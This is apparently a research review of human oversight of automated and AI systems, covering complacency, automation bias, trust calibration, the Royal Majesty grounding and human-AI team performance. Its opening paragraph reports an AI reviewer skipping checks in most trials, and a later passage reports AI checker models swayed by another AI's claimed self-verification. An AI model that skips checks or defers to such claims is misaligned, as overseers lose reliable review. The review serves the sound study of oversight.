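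When errors are rare, a thorough check may also not be worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a case where checking every line of a draft financial statement takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. A full check saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error, because 27 minutes is 4.5% of ten hours. When the experimenters gave an AI reviewer these figures and an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three cases out of four. The same arithmetic applies to people, though the AI's behaviour isn't evidence of how they would act.

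### People checking AI outputs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight depends on reliably detecting errors. They propose using signal detection theory to study what affects detection. Features of the task, the system and the person may change an overseer's sensitivity to errors, their willingness to report one, or both. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also treat monitoring as signal detection in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, as part of a wider framework for oversight.

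Their approach shows a weakness in judging overseers by accuracy. If 1% of outputs are wrong, an overseer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. The reviewer in the example, who catches four errors in five, is right only about 95% of the time.

Langer and colleagues include unfair outputs among the errors an overseer should detect, which requires the employer to choose a standard of fairness first. Suppose an AI system shortlists the same proportion of men as of women, although the two groups differ in qualifications. An overseer who objects has caught an error by one standard and raised a false alarm by another.

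Newer experiments support separating sensitivity from criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an AI recommendation changed how much evidence people wanted before deciding. People whose AI system helped them weigh hypotheses kept roughly the threshold they would have had without AI. Overall performance was similar, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a comparable shift when AI models did the checking. They gave five models recommendations to approve or reject, some with an account of how another AI system had supposedly checked its work. The models caught nearly every error with or without the account. But as the account became more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Half the recommendations were wrong and the models could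 always see the evidence against them, so the test is weak evidence of how models would handle rare or hidden errors.

The best level of suspicion depends on how accurate the system is compared with the person overseeing it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who accept or reject an AI system's advice. Accepting advice more readily improves their results if the system is more accurate than they are, but can worsen their results if it is less accurate. An overseer therefore needs to know how reliable the system currently is.

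It is less clear whether overseers get worse during a session. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pairs of texts and chose the one that seemed human. Their choices hardly differed between the early, middle and late parts of a session. But they had to make a choice for every pair, so the study did not test how well people watch for rare faults.

Evidence from professional work suggests that people let many AI errors through. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites research by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. That rate alone doesn't show whether the physicians overlooked the rest or noticed something odd and let it pass.

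*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) describes the rise in approvals as steady, with no sign that the reviews' language deteriorated.

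This looks like a rising criterion. The code changes stayed about the same size, so easier work is a less likely explanation, but size is a poor guide to correctness. Without knowing which changes were faulty, nobody can tell whether the reviewers had become careless or had learned that the agents' code was usually sound.

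## Why people stop checking reliable systems

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than is warranted, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Research on it raises the same doubt about whether people are being careless or are rightly confident. Aviation investigators used the word "complacency" for years before anyone measured the behaviour. In 1981 the psychologist Earl Wiener called for research on it because the word appeared so often in accident reports.

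### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a simple flight simulation on a PC. Each participant kept a drifting marker on target and managed the fuel by hand, while also monitoring the engines. An automatic routine corrected most engine faults, but participants had to catch the ones it missed.

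The routine caught 88% of engine faults throughout for one group and 52% for another. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions. Accounts differ slightly on the lower level. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) gives the two levels as 56.25% and 87.5%, or 9 and 14 faults in every 16.

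In one experiment, participants detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability varied. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants caught nearly every failure regardless of how reliable the automation was.

Surprisingly, people did about as badly with the less reliable constant system as with the more reliable one. The less reliable system missed almost half of all faults, so it was hardly reliable in the everyday sense, and it gave its users more failures to learn from than the alternating routine did. What seems to have mattered was the automation's consistency. Prinzel suggests that people form an early impression of a system and don't reconsider it while the system keeps behaving the same way. That would explain why the alternating routine kept people alert,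 although the experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

### Where the attention goes

The participants who missed two-thirds of the failures had apparently been giving their attention to the work where it had an immediate effect. They were busy with two manual tasks, and the marker drifted away as soon as they neglected it, while the engines usually required no action. Laziness is a poor explanation for these results, because people caught almost every failure when the experimenters removed the manual tasks, even though they then had every opportunity to slack off.

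The vigilance decrement can't explain the results by itself either. Its classic condition is watching gauges with nothing else to do, yet people did best in that condition. The participants with alternating automation also watched for just as long as the others. But vigilance research would predict a decline at about 20 minutes, so the time spent watching may have contributed.

Molloy and Parasuraman found more direct evidence of this in 1996, when they made the automation fail only once in a half-hour session, which is closer to real work with a reliable system. People were less likely to notice the failure if they had other tasks to do, and less likely to notice it if it happened late in the session than if it happened early.

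In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether participants monitored poorly because they weren't looking at the engine gauges. They moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, and Prinzel reports that people still monitored constant automation poorly. Another team that included Parasuraman superimposed the gauges on the tracking display, where participants had to look anyway. Participants still missed failures directly in front of them because their attention was on the marker.

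Other people look less often at the information they are supposed to check. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers with software that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the software failed to predict a conflict, controllers were less likely to spot it than when they worked without the software. Eye tracking showed that those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often. Employers could use eye tracking to identify overseers who don't look, but it wouldn't identify those who look without noticing.

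Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention, and thought that limited attention also helps to explain why people follow wrong advice from a machine.

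Attention can also drift when there is no competing task. Stephen Casner, a pilot and aviation psychologist, and Jonathan Schooler asked 16 commercial jet pilots to monitor a simulated routine flight while automation navigated and steered. According to UC Santa Barbara's description of the results, interruptions relieved the monotony but caused lapses, and the pilots' minds wandered even when nothing interrupted them. Removing an overseer's other tasks therefore doesn't guarantee good monitoring, even though it worked in short laboratory sessions.

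### A null result and the weak role of trust

The first experimenters to look for complacency didn't find it. In 1989 Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone gave people a simulated air traffic control task, with or without an automated aid that advised them on possible collisions. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late. People with the aid were slower to react to the first failure but faster to react to the second, whereas growing complacency should have made them slower still.

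Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suggested that this result arose because the session was too short and the participants had only one task. The session's length is an unconvincing explanation, since participants in their own study showed the effect after 20 minutes. The single task is a much better explanation, because their participants also monitored well when they had nothing else to do. The early failure may also have put Thackray and Touchstone's participants on guard for the rest of the session.

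Prinzel cites research that found only a modest relationship between people's attitudes to automation and how well they monitored it, which suggests that complacency is more than excessive trust. A pilot who trusts an autopilot completely can still check it because the procedures require it, while one who distrusts it may be too busy to look.

In Prinzel's experiment, people who were confident in their ability to monitor were less prone to complacency, but also less ready to use automation to manage their workload. An employer who tries to make overseers more self-reliant could therefore leave them overloaded.

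### How often a system is worth checking

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure does not prove that someone was complacent. A person with several things to watch has to look away from each of them some of the time, and even with the best possible schedule they will miss failures that come and go between looks. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and then show that they looked less often.

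The overseer of a system that runs continuously has to decide how often to check it, rather than whether to check a single draft, as with the financial statement in the previous section. Suppose an AI system processes invoices all day and an overseer inspects its work every T hours. Each check costs c, the system fails λ times an hour on average, and a failure costs d for every hour that nobody notices it.

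Checking then costs c/T an hour. A failure can begin at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts T/2 hours before the overseer finds it. The expected total cost per hour is:

C(T) = c/T + λdT/2

The first term falls as the overseer checks less often, and the second rises. The total is lowest when they are equal, which gives the best interval between checks:

T* = √(2c / λd)

Suppose a check takes the overseer one minute, and an unnoticed failure creates 20 minutes of repair work for every hour it lasts.

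| How often the system fails | Best interval between checks | Average time until someone notices a failure | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours | 12 seconds |

When the system becomes a hundred times as reliable, the overseer should check it a tenth as often and will take ten times as long to notice each failure. Continuing to check every hour would incur about five times the lowest possible cost. A researcher who measured only the delay would probably still call the less frequent checking complacency.

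The same formula also shows that rare checks are indefensible when an unnoticed failure does enough damage, even if the system is reliable. If an unnoticed failure of the more reliable system did a hundred times as much damage per hour, the best interval would be one hour again. Some failures do little damage at first and then a great deal at once, as when a ship drifts towards rocks. In such cases, having at least one check between the failure and the disaster matters more than the average delay in noticing the failure.

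The calculation assumes that the overseer knows how often the system fails. Someone who rarely checks gets little evidence about that and may count undiscovered failures as successes. They could then choose the best checking interval for a failure rate that is much too low. The calculation also assumes that a check always reveals a failure if there is one, which the superimposed gauges give good reason to doubt.

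Moray and Inagaki's objection limits what the 1993 experiment can prove. The experiment shows that attention moved away from the engines. But without a measure of how serious a missed engine fault is compared with a badly tracked marker, nobody can say whether catching 33% of failures means that too much attention moved.

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Their model compared the efficiency of different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Unlike in the invoice example, the best way to divide attention was the same at every level of reliability. When they applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently, which supports the charge that they divided their attention badly.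 However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should make it less efficient, so they may have been learning a new task.

Moray and Inagaki also thought the word "complacency" put the blame in the wrong place. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". A system's design affects how often a sensible person will check it. Checking takes more effort when an overseer has to open three screens than when the answer is visible at a glance, so the best interval between checks is longer.

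### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track, using positions from a satellite navigation (GPS) receiver. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

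The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and compass heading without accounting for wind or current. It marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer hadn't programmed it to read that mark. For more than 34 hours, the wind and sea pushed the ship off its track without anyone on the bridge realising. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

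The receiver gave a warning that was easy to miss. It chirped for one second and then displayed two small abbreviations, "SOL" and "DR", on a screen in the chart room behind the main console. The installer hadn't connected a louder external alarm. Officers read positions from that screen every hour to plot on a chart. They knew what the abbreviations meant, but all of them testified that they hadn't seen them. Like the participants with the superimposed gauges, they seem to have looked at the display without noticing the warning.

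The hourly plot only copied the GPS position onto paper, so it was not an independent check on the GPS. The officers also relied on an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was on dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. A depth alarm might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning, but somebody had left it at the harbour setting of zero.

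The ship also carried Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, which showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems twice on the last evening and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them.

In the final hours, the officers interpreted what they saw to fit the display. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes should have been, and assumed it was the right one. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck 17 miles to the west. After the watch changed, lookouts reported red lights, but the second officer took no action. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that it had been sighted, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. When a lookout later reported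 blue and white water ahead, the second officer again did nothing.

The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, deficient design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to respond to the cues. It cited the 1993 experiment as evidence that people are poor monitors of automated systems. The experiment matches the accident less closely than this suggests, because its participants failed when manual tasks kept them busy. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual of nearly the opposite danger, that operators with little to do might fail to monitor the system. The two cases are more alike in how consistent the automation was. The NTSB thought that three and a half years of reliable GPS may have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source.

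Moray and Inagaki's standard still gives grounds for criticising the officers. They checked every hour, but their checks couldn't reveal the failure. Comparing the GPS with Loran-C would have meant reading one more display, perhaps a minute's work each hour, and failing to do so put a ship with 1,509 people on board at risk. Using two independent sources was already established practice at sea, so the criticism doesn't depend on hindsight.

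The equipment's designers may also bear some responsibility for the grounding. The NTSB found that an alarm that kept sounding until someone silenced it would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda. Either better monitoring or better equipment could have prevented the grounding, but an investigator who attributes it only to complacency will tend to recommend only better monitoring.

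### Whether complacency explains anything

Sidney Dekker, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods have objected to this whole way of explaining failures. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that some popular concepts in the field are everyday notions with scientific-sounding names. They say these concepts replace one label with another without describing a testable mechanism.

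Complacency is an easy target for this criticism. An investigator who says the officers missed the warning because they were complacent is arguing in a circle if the only evidence of complacency is that they missed it. The investigator also knows from the grounding how important the letters "DR" were, but to the officers beforehand they were small characters on the screen of a receiver that had worked well for years.

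Definitions of complacency don't help much. Wiener called it a state with "a low index of suspicion", while the coding manual for a US system of aviation safety reports called it a kind of self-satisfaction. Aerossurance describes a paper by Gemma Innes-Jones that found definitions in terms of boredom, overconfidence, contentment and several other things. If any of these will do, the term could fit almost any missed failure. British rail investigators classified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents they examined. That may be accurate, but such a broad category gives little idea of what to change.

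Explaining missed checks as a defect in the operator also fits the field's old habit of measuring people against machines. *The ironies of human factors* quotes Fitts, writing in 1951, on "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine".

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against the critics who had dismissed these concepts. Researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiological responses and self-reports, and can distinguish them from performance. Parasuraman and his colleagues therefore rejected the charge that claims about these concepts were unfalsifiable.

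Complacency isn't one of the three concepts, so their reply doesn't directly defend it, but it does suggest a fair test. A concept is useful if researchers can measure it without relying on the failure it is supposed to explain. Complacency, defined as self-satisfaction, does badly on this test. Nobody measured how satisfied the Royal Majesty's officers were, and attitudes to automation predict monitoring only modestly in the laboratory.

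Complacency holds up much better against Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism when it is defined as a pattern of checking. An experimenter can record how often people look at a display and compare that with how often they should, all before anything fails. The claim that reliable automation reduces checking can also be tested and found false in a given setting, as it apparently was in Thackray and Touchstone's study. The criticism therefore applies to the mental state that investigators infer after an accident, but not to the experimental finding that people divide their attention differently when an automated system performs consistently.

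Innes-Jones recommends that investigators drop the word "complacency" and ask instead whether people failed to perceive a risk, or perceived it and accepted it, because the two call for different responses. An officer who doesn't know that the GPS can switch to dead reckoning needs information, while one who knows but doesn't compare the GPS position with Loran-C may need a firmer procedure or a display that makes the comparison easy. An investigator who still uses the word should at least state what the operator ought to have checked, and how often, according to a standard that existed before the accident.

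## Why people follow wrong advice from a machine

The Royal Majesty's officers checked too little, but they also acted on what their equipment showed, holding their course because the GPS put the ship on track. Many systems also recommend what to do. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias, in which people use a machine's advice instead of searching for information themselves. In a later study of airline pilots, they and their colleagues called it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental short cut.

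The short cut can lead to errors of omission and commission. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system gives no alert. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a pharmacist may rely on software to spot dangerous drug combinations. The pharmacist makes an error of omission by dispensing one because no warning appeared, and an error of commission by withholding a safe drug because of a mistaken warning.

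### How often people make these errors

In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which eighty students flew simulated flights. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong recommendation for another six. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always correct.

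People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet the aid improved their overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89, because it helped with the 88 events it handled correctly. An employer who looked only at the overall scores would miss the new errors.

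On average, participants thought the aid's recommendations were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy doesn't explain these results.

Professional crews make the same errors. In a flight simulation that Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani reported in 1992, crews had to decide which of two damaged engines to shut down. An electronic checklist recommended shutting down the less damaged one, and 75% of the crews using it did so, compared with 25% of crews using a paper checklist. Crews with the electronic checklist also discussed less information before deciding. The airline pilots Mosier and colleagues studied tended to remember supporting cues that had never appeared.

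A second person doesn't necessarily help. Skitka had 144 students do the flight task alone or in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so a pair did not have twice as much attention for the flight task, but second crew members in real cockpits have other work too. Telling participants they must verify every recommendation made no reliable difference either.

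### Failing to look, failing to notice and deferring

A person who follows wrong advice from a machine may never have looked for other evidence, or may have seen it and discounted it. They may also have deferred to the machine as an authority. Alberdi et al. argue that the term "over-reliance" hides these differences and can lead to the wrong remedy, since more training won't address every cause.

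Skitka tested whether people follow a wrong computer because they don't check the gauges or because they check them and discount the readings. Two hundred students read about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed, so they didn't have to check the gauges themselves. They were told how reliable each source was and could side with either. On average they showed no preference for the computer, so Skitka concluded that the participants in the flight experiment had probably failed to check their gauges.

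That conclusion is only partly convincing. In the aircraft scenario, some students consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges, so their biases cancelled out to an average of zero. The students also weren't busy, and they saw each source's reliability printed beside it, which few real displays show. In the car and reactor scenarios, students also favoured whichever source indicated that they should act. This may explain some errors of commission in the flight experiment, where the aid usually recommended an action.

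In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded what people looked at before they accepted advice. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in which each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it. Forty-two had an aid that diagnosed faults. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 accepted it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

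Of the 18 participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened all the readings they needed, but the other 11 had. Participants who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, whereas those who accepted it spent no extra time, as if they had noticed nothing wrong.

To find out what such people had taken in, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. Eleven accepted it:

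| What they had done | Participants |
|---|---|
| Opened only some of the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened all of them, but couldn't correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Opened all of them, knew they contradicted the aid, and accepted its diagnosis anyway | 1 |

Three of the four who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much too low. Like the pilots' false memories, this suggests that advice can shape what people believe they saw, although questions asked afterwards can't show whether people made the mistake while looking or while remembering.

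Participants rarely discounted evidence in this experiment, but the readings contradicted the aid unambiguously. A mammogram is much less clear, and a radiologist who studies one carefully may still shift their judgement towards the software's suggestion. That can be reasonable if the software is usually right.

There is weaker evidence that people defer to machines because they are machines. Skitka's participants made more errors of both kinds if they agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility, but they answered that question after the task, so some may have been excusing their performance. A better test is to keep the advice the same and vary whether it appears to come from a machine or a person. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc did this in experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, reported in 2023. Neither the general public nor a sample of 1,345 civil servants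 followed an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them wary, but the earlier participants had shown no preference for the algorithm either.

### Matching trust to reliability

In an influential 2004 account of how much people should trust automation, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People tend to rely on a system when they shouldn't if they trust it too much, and to reject useful help if they trust it too little.

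A person's trust in a system can be right on average but wrong for particular tasks. Suppose an AI system reads X-rays correctly 95% of the time for one disease and 65% of the time for another. If the diseases are equally common, a doctor who expects it to be right 80% of the time for both is correct on average, but trusts it too little for the first disease and too much for the second. Lee and See therefore also asked how precisely people's trust reflects differences in capability, and whether it applies to a particular function at a particular time or only to the system as a whole.

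One theory is that people base their trust in an automated system on its past performance, on how it works and on what its designers built it to do. Past performance is the easiest of these to study in the laboratory. In the second life-support experiment, a wrong diagnosis at the start caused a sharp fall in trust. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the fall, and trust never reached the level reported by people who had seen no early failure.

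How much people checked the system did not closely follow how much they trusted it. Even after their trust recovered, people who had seen the early failure opened about 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for those who hadn't. They were also less likely to accept the wrong diagnosis at the end. Only 2 out of 44 did so, compared with 9 out of 44 people who had not experienced a failure. An employer who wants to know whether overseers check an AI system should therefore measure their checking, because a survey of their trust could mislead.

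### Why people reject good advice

In 1997 Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is relying on automation when one shouldn't, and it includes automation bias. Disuse is neglecting or switching off automation that would help. They identified false alarms as a major cause of disuse.

When faults are rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate system are false, just as most of a reviewer's flags are false when errors are rare. An operator who keeps finding nothing wrong is soon tempted to ignore the alarms, and an operator who ignores them will miss the real faults too.

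Some operators go further and silence the alarm. In 1987 a Conrail locomotive crew in Maryland ran past signals into the path of a passenger train, and 16 people died. Investigators found that somebody had muffled the cab's warning whistle with tape.

People also reject good advice even when there is no history of false alarms. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. On the study's figures, they were right about 74% of the time, but would apparently have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every suggestion. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis when the AI agreed with it, which is hard to explain as confidence in their own judgement.

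### When adding a person makes the AI worse

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Correct result | Error of commission (misuse) |
| **The person rejects it** | Usually an error (disuse) | Correct, if the person's own answer is right |

Whether the person improves on the AI depends on the balance between disuse and successful correction. Let q be the share of the AI's answers that are right. Let r be the share of those right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones, and s the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person corrects. Together they are right in this share of cases:

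q(1 − r) + (1 − q)s

This is higher than q, the AI's accuracy alone, only if:

s / r > q / (1 − q)

If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Consider somebody who corrects 40% of the AI's errors and spoils only 5% of its right answers, over 1,000 cases:

| AI's accuracy alone | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy of person and AI together |
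|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | 78.5% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 98% | 8 | 49 | 93.9% |

The person has the same skill in each row, but with the most accurate AI they raise the number of errors from 20 to 61, because they correct eight and introduce 49. Somebody who approved everything without reading it would leave only the original 20. The person is still well worth keeping if the errors they correct could kill someone and the ones they introduce waste a few minutes each.

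Experiments show the same dependence on whether the person or the machine is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' scores.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
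|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to accept the AI's answer.

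Experiments that used the same design for different tasks illustrate this. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds, and with the AI they scored 69% and 90%. Because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, people could improve on it in either one only if they were at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. To reach 90% on the birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. To fall to 69% on the reviews, they must have changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

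Comparing a person and machine together with the better of the two alone is a demanding test, because an employer may not know in advance which is better, and may have legal or ethical reasons to keep a person involved. The results also varied greatly between experiments. About 85% of the results concerned decisions between fixed options, where the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In the 34 results on creating content, the combination did slightly better (+0.19), but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no difference.

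Generative AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the calculation, since a person who never reviews the AI's right answers can't change them to wrong ones.

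The earlier analysis found that explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference, but the newer one found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation. This could be due to better explanations from newer systems, or to other features of the experiments that included explanations.

### Whether expertise protects professionals

Much of the controlled research on professionals comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

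| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to accuracy when the machine's suggestion was right. It helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The machine's suggestions were wrong 30% of the time straight after a perfect run, which is unlike ordinary use of a tested product, so these figures don't predict how often people would make mistakes in a hospital.

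More recent studies also find less experienced people more vulnerable to wrong advice, usually with smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 study of radiography, correct feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points. Students gained about as much (13.0 points) but lost twice as much (9.6 points). In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, which tested doctors and students on ear infections in 2025, students and the least experienced doctors were the most likely to follow wrong advice. They were also the most likely to stick to a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right, so their problem was telling good advice from bad rather than trusting the system too much.

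Comparing people's accuracy after right and wrong advice can exaggerate automation bias. In 2026 *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. Some of that gap may exist because cases that mislead an AI system are also hard for people. Comparing the clinicians' answers with their own unaided judgement avoids this problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level. The paper also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify.

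In a 2026 trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, pathologists harmfully adopted a wrong AI answer in only 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total, and improvements outnumbered losses. But that total includes all the cases where the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in 5% of observations, its errors misled the pathologists 4% of the time, but if it was wrong in 1%, they did so 20% of the time. The system did little harm as used, which is what a hospital most needs to know, but the trial doesn't establish that the pathologists were good at spotting errors.

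Doctors using AI haven't reliably outperformed AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but neither approach clearly outperformed the AI alone.

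Recruiters may also judge less carefully when the AI is better. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes the management scholar Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability. By that account, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI. Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' judgements against the applicants' scores on an international test of adult skills. Most employers can't make a similar check because they never find out how rejected applicants would have performed.

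## Losing track of what the system is doing

An automated system can also stop working or hand its task back, leaving someone to do it without advice. People who have been watching a system instead of running it tend to take over slowly and make poor decisions at first. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, after the control loop in which an operator acts, sees the effect and adjusts the next action. Bainbridge thought such operators lose both their skill and their up-to-date picture of the process. Skill usually takes months or years to fade, but operators can lose the picture within a single session, so that loss is much easier to study in a laboratory.

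### The experiment by Endsley and Kiris

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to recommend decisions. They compared five ways of sharing the work:

| Level | Expert system | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Did nothing | Decided and acted |
| Decision support | Recommended a decision | Decided and acted |
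| Consensual | Decided, and acted if the participant agreed | Agreed or refused |
| Monitored | Decided and acted unless stopped | Could veto |
| Full automation | Decided and acted | Watched |

The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had worked with full automation took longest to decide. The delay was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where participants had kept some part in the decisions.

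Endsley and Kiris also used questions to test participants' situation awareness, which was worst under full automation. Participants could still report the basic facts, but they understood less well what those facts meant for their goals. Workload was about the same at every level of automation, so overload can't explain why some of them lost track.

### Why watching gives a poorer picture than acting

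*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) compares an operator who controls a process with one who accepts or rejects a computer's actions. Both scan the displays, but only the operator in control plans, chooses a response and carries it out.

Suppose a reactor operator opens a cooling valve and expects the temperature to level off within two minutes. If the temperature keeps rising, the operator is likely to notice because the reading contradicts a prediction. Someone watching an automatic controller open the same valve sees the same reading but may not have made a prediction that it could contradict.

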